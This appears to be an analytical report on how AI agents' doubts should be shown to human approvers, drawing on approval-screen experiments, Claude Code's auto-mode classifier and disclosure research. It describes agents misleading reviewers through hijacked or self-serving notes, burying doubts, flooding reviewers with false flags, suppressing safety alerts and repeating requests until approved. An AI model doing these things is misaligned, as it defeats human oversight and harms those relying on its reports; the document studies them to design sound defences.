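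In OpenAI's design, a confession comes after the answer and can't change it, but a doubt on an approval prompt is meant to influence the reviewer's decision. If the reviewer refuses the deletion because of the note, the agent loses the score for finishing the job, so the rewards for honesty and for the task are no longer separate. During training, a developer could remove this penalty for honesty by scoring the proposed action in a simulation as though the reviewer had never seen the note, and scoring the note on its own. The developer would also have to keep real reviewers' approvals out of later training, or the agent could learn from them that prompts without doubts are approved more often.

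## How an agent's words can mislead the person approving

The fifth premise in the case for showing suspicions is that nobody can use the notes to mislead reviewers. But if the approval prompt for deleting "exports" has a space for the agent's doubts, the agent can write anything there, and the administrator will read it just before deciding. Agents sometimes misreport their work even without an attacker, and people often fail to notice that an agent is compromised.

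### Three sources of misleading notes

An agent hijacked by prompt injection may write whatever suits the attacker. An agent may also repeat a falsehood that it believes. If someone plants a document that falsely accuses the account holder of theft, the agent may believe it and warn the administrator. Training the agent to be honest would not help in this second case, but showing the administrator where the claim came from might.

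An agent with its own aims could write notes that serve them, such as doubts about any change that would limit its access. This is the most speculative way an agent's words could mislead, because in experiments the researchers usually supply the aim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in which researchers gave a model a covert goal, sometimes with instructions to use particular manipulative cues. But an agent with such an aim might manipulate people without being instructed to. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites earlier work in which models told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority.

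An agent trained to win approval could write misleading notes even if it has no hidden aim and no attacker is involved. If reviewers approve more often when a prompt includes a small doubt that they can easily dismiss, training will teach the agent to include such doubts. This would bias the agent's notes on every prompt, so a developer could detect the problem by comparing thousands of past notes with what happened afterwards. A hijacked agent might write honest notes for months and then a single false one, which this comparison would miss.

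### What a misleading note can do

A misleading note could draw attention to a trivial doubt. For example, the agent might warn that some file names in "exports" contain spaces. The administrator checks, finds that the spaces are harmless, and approves the deletion, feeling that they have reviewed it.

A note could also bury a serious doubt, perhaps by mentioning the recent write near the end of a long list of routine observations. Or it could cast suspicion on a legitimate request, such as one from a colleague to install a security update.

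The first two kinds of note may contain no false statements, so a developer who tests an agent's honesty by looking for lies could miss them.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how the framing of an AI system's explanations affected more than 200 people's trust in its answers. For wrong answers, the researchers varied the explanation's reasoning, evidence, tone and layout to keep people's trust. People reported almost as much trust in these answers as in correct ones with ordinary explanations. The most effective explanations resembled expert writing, with authoritative evidence and a neutral tone.

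The styles of reasoning in the experiment included acknowledging uncertainty, so an agent's expression of doubt can be part of an attempt to persuade. People's trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation given with it and carried over little from one task to the next, although it gradually fell when they repeatedly caught misleading explanations. A reviewer who catches one misleading note may therefore trust the next almost as much. However, the main results concern the trust people reported, which may differ from what they would approve.

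### A screen that the agent cannot write

One defence is a trusted display, which software outside the agent's control generates from recorded facts. Kodathala and colleagues propose this kind of display, and in October 2026 they compared it with the agent's own description. Their display listed what each action would do and to whom, and included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted.

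Fifteen language models from nine companies acted as approvers, judging 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. When the models saw only the agent's description, they refused 30% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. When they saw the card, they refused 98% of the harmful requests and 16% of the harmless ones. In one harmful request, an email to the user's boss would also have gone to a stranger whom the agent's description left out. All 15 models approved this request when they saw only the description and refused it when they saw the card.

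Greater strictness cannot explain most of this improvement. For three of the eight kinds of attack, the description contained no sign of the attack, so the models caught none of them from the description and all of them from the card. One harmful request had the same description as a harmless one, so no approver could have told them apart without more information.

Most refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test. Kodathala and colleagues had used placeholder text instead of real messages and reports. The card showed this text and the description did not, so the models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder. They gave this reason in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those 88 the refusal rate for harmless requests would be about 2%. The flaw cannot explain the improvement on harmful requests, because the models would have caught 92% of those even if every refusal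 that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

The difference between 16% and 2% would matter in ordinary work. If 995 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a 16% rate means 159 needless refusals and a 2% rate means about 20. Both numbers would probably be lower in practice, because most harmless requests look less suspicious than the ones in this test.

Kodathala and colleagues also used simulated approvers, simple programs that follow fixed rules. In 609 test cases, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting something harmful. For an approver that compared the screen with the user's task, the card cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 3%. For an approver that believed the agent's words whenever they were on the screen, the success rate was 54% with or without the card, and it fell to 5% only when the researchers removed the agent's words.

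Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any language model, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The explanation, which appeared in a box marked untrusted, therefore did no measurable harm to these approvers, but it made the card useless for the simulated approver that believed the agent.

Kodathala and colleagues tested a simulated approver, not people, and programmed it to be gullible. Their results therefore show what would happen if reviewers believed the agent, not whether they do. Language models are also a poor guide to human reviewers, since a model can read every field on the hundredth card as carefully as on the first. An accurate screen is not enough if people don't read it. In Anthropic's test with professional testers, the prompt showed the dangerous command itself, and 86% of the testers still failed to refuse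 it.

### Evidence from people

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* offers some evidence that a better screen can help people. Participants approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed evidence from a monitor's records. They approved fewer still when the software combined this evidence into a statement of the action's consequences, though the size of this further benefit is very uncertain. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than people who saw a plain log.

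The paper warns that such a summary is "a new point of trust", because a confident but wrong one could mislead reviewers just as an agent's note could. It recommends linking every claim to evidence and marking any gaps clearly. It also calls for an experiment to test whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong summaries.

The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* lowered people's trust in a manipulative chatbot. Among 488 people, the beliefs of those who used it also shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden aim than the beliefs of those who did not. This suggests that people can use warnings about an agent that come from outside the agent. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the result does not show whether people using the interface would also have resisted good advice.

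A more basic limitation is that a trusted display shows only what its developers chose to include. From a delete command, software can generate a card with the folder's name and size and a notice that the deletion is permanent. The card won't mention a recent write to the folder unless a developer added a check for it. The agent's note is valuable because the agent may notice something nobody planned for, but for the same reason the software may have no record to check the note against.

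### What happens when human advisers admit a conflict of interest

An agent's note about itself resembles the disclosures that regulators often require of human advisers. A doctor, for example, may have to tell patients about payments from a drug company. In theory, patients can then be more sceptical of the doctor's advice.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew it was worth between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who saw the jar for ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and estimated the value. The experimenters paid all estimators for accuracy, but they paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy and others for getting the estimator to guess too high. The table uses the fuller results in Cain's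 dissertation of the same name. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's average pay per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

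When the conflict was disclosed, advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. The gap between suggestions and estimates grew by only about $2.50, and even that increase could be due to chance. Estimators therefore made larger errors when they knew about the conflict.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advice got worse. Advisers may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned (moral licensing). Or they may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate (strategic exaggeration).

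The coin task was flawed because people tended to underestimate how much was in the jars, so inflated advice could push an estimate closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were further off because they varied more. A second experiment in Cain's dissertation avoided this problem by asking 261 people about house prices, which they could judge better. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when it was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it, compared with about $204,500 for advisers without one. A later replication with house prices again found that disclosure made advice more biased but had little or no effect on the accuracy of the people who received it.

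Other experiments had different results. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, deception and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can make advice more or less biased, depending on whether advisers think the norm is to put themselves or their clients first.

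Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, suggest that disclosure helped in several experiments because recipients could tell that the adviser had lied, or could punish the adviser for it. In ordinary life, a biased adviser can usually claim to have given honest advice that turned out badly.

### How far this applies to an agent's admissions

The findings about advisers may not carry over to agents. Moral licensing depends on guilt, and these experiments give no reason to expect it in a language model. But training could produce strategic exaggeration. If reviewers discount an agent's proposals whenever it admits a doubt, and training rewards approval, the agent may learn to pair each admission with stronger arguments for going ahead.

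The findings about people who receive advice are more relevant, because a reviewer is in a similar position. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who was trying to make them answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. This is a reason to doubt that marking an agent's explanation as untrusted will stop it from swaying people, although prose may affect them differently than a number does.

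People may see an admission as a sign of honesty. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) found that people discounted advice more when advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest added that the law required them to do so. Similarly, a reviewer might give an agent less credit for candour if told in the prompt that the software requires the agent to list its doubts.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, found that disclosure can increase the pressure people feel to follow advice they distrust, if they feel obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. Reviewers probably feel less obliged to software, but they may still feel obliged to the colleague who asked for the work.

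Robertson's *Biased Advice* (2010) offers advice closer to what a reviewer needs. Robertson repeated the estimators' half of the coin experiment online, using simulated advice based on the original results. Disclosure again left people worse off because it came with worse advice. People with no adviser missed the true value by $11.65 on average, so those who rejected biased advice had little else to base an estimate on. Robertson concludes that disclosure is more useful when the adviser knows little more than the person being advised, and that access to an unbiased adviser helps most.

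By this reasoning, a reviewer who cannot read shell commands would gain little from an agent's admission that it might be biased. A trusted display could be the unbiased adviser. An administrator who can inspect the server is better able to reject the agent's advice.

Disclosing a conflict of interest also differs from reporting a discovery. A client who hears "My employer profits if you buy this" still doesn't know how far to discount the advice, whereas the administrator could easily expose a false claim about the recent write. Reporting a discovery is therefore closer to the experiments in which recipients could identify lies and disclosure worked better. An agent that reports only a vague doubt can still claim, as a human adviser can, that it was simply wrong.

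### Is a warning safer to accept than a reassurance?

One argument for showing notes despite these risks is that false reassurance can do more harm than false caution. If an agent falsely reassures the administrator, the company may permanently lose "exports", whereas the worst direct result of false caution is a needless refusal, which the administrator can reverse tomorrow by approving the deletion. A reviewer could therefore let notes count against an action but never in its favour.

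To apply this rule, the reviewer has to look at which decision a note encourages, because its tone can mislead. The earlier warning about a full disk, for example, sounds cautious but encourages approval. A trivial doubt can also encourage approval once the administrator has checked it and found nothing wrong. Under the rule, resolving a doubt should leave the administrator no more willing to approve than before reading it. That is hard in practice, since in earlier experiments people who missed problems often found the presence of warnings reassuring.

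False accusations are a more serious problem for the argument. If the agent writes that the staff account may be stolen, the administrator may refuse the request, and the company might also lock the account or question an employee. Approving the request later would not undo the damage to that person's reputation. The argument therefore applies to delaying the deletion while someone checks, but not to acting against the person accused.

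A needless refusal or delay can also do serious harm when the action is protective. Suppose an agent is about to install an urgent security update or a monitor that would restrict its access. If the agent talks the reviewer out of approving, it could leave a system open to attack or avoid supervision.

Sabotage through notes is a smaller concern when the agent is also doing the work, because it could just not propose the update. A note at least leaves a record that someone can question later. The risk is greater when an agent comments on other agents' proposals or on people's work, because its notes can stop good work that it could not otherwise block.

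False warnings can also lead a reviewer to approve more harmful requests, because they take time to check. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, an agent flags 4 of the 5 harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones, and the reviewer spends 108 minutes checking all 54 flags. Suppose a hijacked agent adds 200 false flags. Checking all 254 would take almost eight and a half hours. If the reviewer still has only 108 minutes, checks 54 flags at random and approves the rest, the expected number of harmful requests caught falls from 4 to less than 1.

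Kodathala and colleagues found a related weakness in approval prompts. When an agent could send unlimited requests, one simulated approver always let a harmful one through eventually. Limiting the number of requests reduced the attack's success rate to between 45% and 60%. These figures depend on assumptions about how often the approver makes mistakes, so they don't predict how people would behave. But the researchers could check for such limits in seven agent systems, and none of them limited requests within a run. If an agent can also attach unlimited warnings, reviewers can't safely treat each warning as harmless.

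## Which suspicions to show, to whom and in what form

Warnings take time to check and can mislead, so a designer has to choose which ones to show reviewers. The sixth premise in the case for showing suspicions is that the person approving the action is the best person to receive them. Whether that is true depends partly on the form of the warning, since an administrator can do more with a timestamp and a link to a log than with a vague sentence about "exports".

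### Four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, compared four approval screens for actions that can look harmless on their own. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look ordinary, so a reviewer can catch the problem only by connecting the file's contents with the user's restriction.

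The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of them one kind of screen:

- The bare prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact contents of the request, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instruction and a record of the agent's steps in time order.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the full log but organized them around the consequence. It quoted the user's restriction and stated, just above the buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Links led to the recorded events behind this statement.

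The ledger never showed whether the action broke the user's rule, so participants still had to judge that themselves. Each participant decided on six unsafe and six harmless requests, for 960 decisions in all.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload (0–100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 27 | 1.26 | −0.75 |
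| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 32 | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 44 | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 43 | 1.77 | −0.19 |

The paper does not report sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c), so the last two columns are a separate calculation from the pooled approval rates. They suggest that people with more evidence were stricter and also better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. If people with the bare prompt had become as strict as those with the ledger but no better at telling the requests apart, they would have approved 33% of the unsafe requests and 79% of the harmless ones. People with the ledger approved fewer unsafe requests and more harmless ones than that.

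The 0.5 rise in d′ between the first and last screens is uncertain, because its margin of error would be about 0.5 either way even if all the decisions were independent. The fall of 31 percentage points in unsafe approvals is much clearer, and most of it came from adding information. Organizing the same facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so there may have been no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether they saw the log or the ledger.

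Showing more evidence also has drawbacks. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and the experiment's approval rates hold. Per 1,000 requests, replacing the bare prompt with the ledger would stop about 1.5 more harmful actions, but reviewers would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend almost five more hours deciding. Real reviewers may behave differently, since half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. Still, a company would probably want to reserve this much detail for a minority of prompts.

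A monitor recorded the agent's actions and tracked which files it had made from which others. None of the four screens used the agent's own account of its actions. The experiment therefore supports showing a discovery once software has verified it, but provides no evidence for showing unverified doubts.

For the "exports" folder, a trusted display could quote the request to "clear unused storage", show that something wrote to the folder at 14:05 and that the deletion is permanent, and link to the log. The agent would point out the write, which the software might not otherwise have checked for, and the software would read the timestamp itself before showing it. If the software could not confirm the agent's claim, the display could mark it as unconfirmed. The monitor in the experiment similarly used a separate verdict of "unknown" when evidence was missing. In a test of 120 violations, it raised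 107 alerts, missed 7 violations and returned "unknown" for 6.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends getting the reviewer's independent judgement before showing the agent's recommendation. An approval prompt could, for example, hide the agent's guess that "an indexing program probably made this write" until the administrator has opened the log.

### Letting the agent resolve its own doubt

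Some suspicions don't need to reach a person. An agent that notices the recent write can look up its cause in the system log. It could also propose moving the folder to an archive, which the administrator could easily reverse.

Claude Code relies on the agent in this way. Its warnings to the agent about possible prompt injections include a reminder to focus on what the user asked for. When the automatic checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. Anthropic reports that a mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

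An agent may dismiss a doubt without good evidence, as OpenAI's agent did when it decided it could suppress the safety alerts. An agent should therefore keep a doubt to itself only if it has settled the doubt with checkable evidence or switched to an action the doubt doesn't affect.

### Sending the decision to an automatic checker

Claude Code's auto mode sends many decisions to its classifier instead of the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the software first applies the user's own rules, some of which always require asking the user. It then allows most edits in the working folder and actions that only read files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

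The classifier can't read the agent's explanations, so it wouldn't receive a note there about the recent write to "exports". It does receive the user's messages, most of the agent's tool requests, the project's standing instructions and some facts that ordinary software has looked up. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code checks whether any such changes exist and passes the result to the classifier. Companies can also write their own scripts to attach facts to a tool's results, and the classifier treats these facts as coming from the application. A company could use such a script to report recent writes, which would give the classifier the fact behind the agent's suspicion without relying on the agent's word.

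Some evidence suggests that the classifier is a better recipient of an agent's suspicions than a typical user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where most professional testers did not refuse them. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

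When the classifier blocks an action, the user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list so that the agent may retry it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary approval prompts resume. Auto mode restarts once the user approves the prompted action. If no one is present, a blocked action does not go ahead, but the agent keeps working.

These returns to the user depend on what the classifier blocks, not on what the agent suspects. If the agent doubts an action that the classifier would allow, it has to stop and ask on its own initiative. But auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This makes long jobs faster but removes one of the main occasions for an agent to raise a doubt.

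Clarifying questions matter because the classifier is weakest at judging what the user has authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly authorize the agent to overwrite the shared history. Checking the command can't show what the user meant, so the agent should ask the user.

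It is harder to decide which of the classifier's other uncertain cases a person should see. The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast and errs toward blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the cases in which an agent had overstepped. The second stage rechecks whatever the first has blocked, which lowers the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the share of missed cases to 17%, the figures given earlier.

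A company might send a person every action that the first stage blocks and the second stage clears. Out of 1,000 actions, 5 of them harmful, the person would see about 81 harmless ones and, on average, half a harmful one. About 0.6% of the actions shown would be harmful, barely more than the 0.5% among all actions. The estimate is rough because Anthropic had only 52 cases of overstepping, but it suggests that disagreement between two stages with the same information is a poor reason to interrupt someone. A new fact, such as the recent write, would be a better reason.

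Companies also use the type of action to decide what a person should review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers. An engineer at Nuro built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto turns auto mode off when working on production infrastructure and checks each request by hand. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

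### Saving suspicions for later

An agent can also collect its suspicions and present them after the work is done. This takes less of the reviewer's attention than interrupting them each time, but it suits only actions that someone can undo. A five o'clock digest that mentions the write to "exports" is still useful if the agent archived the folder at noon, but it comes too late if the agent deleted the folder.

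In *READY or Not* (2026), software accepts an agent's finished work if a score, such as the agent's confidence, is above a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person for review. A company can try many thresholds on saved runs without running the agent again. But the paper points out that reviewers' success rate may change with the threshold, because a more selective system may send them harder cases. A company therefore can't assume that reviewers who catch 80% of errors in a broad sample will do as well when they see only the most doubtful work.

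Delay can create extra work even when every action can be undone, because the agent may build on a mistake. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled the trade-off between the time people spend on checks and the time they lose by redoing work. They asked 48 people to supervise agents and correct the agents' mistakes. Checks at points their model chose during the task cut the average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The experiment did not test notes of suspicion, but if an agent's doubt affects many later steps, telling the user at the next planned check is probably better than waiting for the final report.

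### Suspicions about the approver

The sixth premise fails most clearly when the agent suspects the person who will answer the prompt. If a thief has taken over the account, a note about the suspicion would warn them. Asking "Did you really request this?" doesn't help either, because an honest employee and a thief would both say yes.

The suspicion should go to someone else. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes an "escalate" operation for such cases. It sends the decision to a higher authority, which can be a person, an agent with more authority or an outside process, and suspends the agent's work until that authority responds.

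The company has to choose the recipient before the agent starts work. An agent that looks up a contact during the task might find an address the attacker planted, as could have happened in the email case Kodathala and colleagues describe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise recommends defining the escalation route as part of deployment, and notes that an escalation without a named owner cannot lead to an accountable decision. It adds that people need practice to handle rare failures well, so listing a security officer's name is not enough.

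The approver and the second person should see different things. The approver could see only "This deletion needs a second approval", while the second person sees the request, the account's history and any unusual login. The delay might still alert a thief. A company can avoid this by requiring a second approval for every large permanent deletion, whether or not the agent suspects anyone. The approver then couldn't tell from the message whether the agent was suspicious, and an innocent employee would not feel accused.

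A hijacked agent could use the private channel to leak data or discredit an employee, so the company should limit what the agent can send and use software to verify the facts it reports. Employees should also know that the channel exists. Someone who uses an agent at home may have no second person to consult. The agent could then confirm the request through a phone number the account holder registered earlier, or decline it.

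### A rule for deciding what to show

Once a suspicion has a suitable recipient, the designer still has to decide whether it is worth that person's attention. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) treats the value of an alert as its expected benefit minus its expected cost, which depends on what the user is doing at the time. For an approval prompt, this gives a simple rule. Show the suspicion if:

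q·r·L > (1 − q)·s·B + k

Here q is the chance that the suspicion is right and the action would do harm. L is the loss if the harmful action goes ahead, and B is the loss from stopping a harmless one. Showing the note adds r to the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action, and s to the chance that the reviewer stops a harmless one. The last term, k, is the loss from using the reviewer's attention.

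The left side is the loss the note is expected to prevent. The right side is the expected loss from needless refusals plus the loss from time spent reading the note.

In the earlier example, an agent flags 4 of 5 harmful requests and about 50 of 995 harmless ones, so q is 7.4%. Suppose r is 0.3, s is 0.1, a needless refusal costs $200 and reading the note costs $1. If the folder holds data that would cost $20,000 to replace, the note's expected benefit is 0.074 × 0.3 × $20,000 = $444. Its expected cost is 0.926 × 0.1 × $200 + $1 = $19.52, so the agent should show it. If the folder would cost only $50 to replace, the expected benefit is $1.11, which is less than the expected cost, so the agent should leave the note out.

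The two sides are equal when L is about $880. The break-even loss changes considerably with the quality of the note:

| Note | What changes | Show it if the possible loss is above |
|---|---|---|
| The note in the example | – | $880 |
| The agent flags only 0.5% of harmless requests | q rises to 45% | $90 |
| A two-minute check clears every harmless action | s falls to 0 and k rises to $3 | $135 |
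| The note makes the reviewer stricter but no more discerning | r falls to 0.1, the same as s | $2,640 |

A designer can therefore justify showing more notes by making them more accurate or easier to check. If a note reassures reviewers, r is negative, and the designer should leave it out even if the possible loss is large.

The values of r and s in the example are invented but not far from those in the four-screen experiment. Compared with the bare prompt, the ledger raised refusals of unsafe requests by 31 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 6. The ledger was a whole screen of verified evidence, so a sentence from the agent would probably have less effect.

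A company could measure r and s for its own notes by planting known errors among the requests for approval, a test that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends. It would show notes on a random half of these errors and a random half of some known harmless requests. The differences in refusals between requests with and without notes would give r and s.

The attention cost is the hardest value to set, because reading one note can affect how well someone reads the next. Suppose a reviewer prevents $2,000 of expected losses in a day and each extra note reduces that amount by 1%, or $20. Then k rises from $1 to $21, and the break-even loss in the first row of the table rises from $880 to about $1,780. The attention cost could be even higher late in a busy day.

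Before adding fatigue to the model, Turan assumed that letting a seriously dangerous action through was 50 times as bad as a needless prompt, and the model's best policy was to send almost everything to a person. Any version of the rule has the same weakness, because nearly every suspicion seems worth showing if L is large and k stays at $1.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum number of reviews per person. If requests exceeded it, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This limit would also help against an agent that floods reviewers with warnings, provided unread requests wait instead of going ahead.

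### Applying the rule to the six kinds of suspicion

The kinds of suspicion differ in how much a reviewer can learn from them and how much harm a false one does. The table gives a reasonable default for each kind.

| Kind of suspicion | Who should receive it | Form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | Whoever gave the instruction, before the agent proposes an action | A question that sets out the possible meanings | Only that person knows the answer |
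| Low confidence | The software that decides when to ask a person | A score, corrected against the agent's past results | On a prompt, it may raise r and s about equally |
| Discovery | The approver, if the possible loss is large enough | A fact that software has verified, with a link | A check can raise r and keep s low |
| Suspicion of a person | A second approver | The account's recent activity, without an accusation | A false accusation makes B very large |
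| Report on itself | The agent first, then the approver | The missing check, or a line saying "Backup not checked" | The check is often cheap |
| Suspected test | The developer | An entry in a log | It tells the approver little about the action |

When a suspicion is about a person, whether to send a note can depend on its form. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a thief controls the staff account, and that r, s and k are as in the first example. With $20,000 at stake, a note reduces the expected loss by $60. If wrongly stopping the request involves accusing an employee and costs $5,000, the note's expected cost is $496, so it does more harm than good. If wrongly stopping the request means only a short wait for a routine second approval and costs $50, the expected cost is about $6, so the company should send the note.

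Low confidence may still be worth showing on the prompt if the reviewer has little else to go on, but it would be better to send the request to a reviewer who knows more.

An agent that suspects someone has manipulated it should stop, and its report should go to a security team or the developer. Logging the suspicion may also not be enough when an agent suspects it is being tested. For example, if its reasoning shows that it plans to delete files because it thinks they are fake, the software should block the deletion.

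The agent should therefore report important discoveries, and some gaps in its own checks, to the approver first. If the approver also gave the instructions, the agent should ask them about anything ambiguous, usually before it reaches the approval prompt.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will also affect how some companies design these screens. It sets requirements for human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification. An agent that does high-risk work would be covered, but one that clears space on a file server probably would not. Adding a human approver would not change an agent's classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines.

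The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
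- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The article does not mention approval prompts or require a system to report its own doubts. A provider could argue that a note about a recent write helps an overseer detect an anomaly, but a note that gives reviewers false confidence could work against the requirement on automation bias. Providers therefore have a reason to test how notes affect reviewers' decisions.

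Making people aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. General advice to be careful did little to improve people's decisions in the experiments on feedback and warnings, which supports this concern.

For remote biometric identification, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before a company or agency acts on it. EU or national law can make exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control. Verification by two people would also suit an agent's suspicions about an approver, but the Act does not require it for approval prompts in general.

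Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
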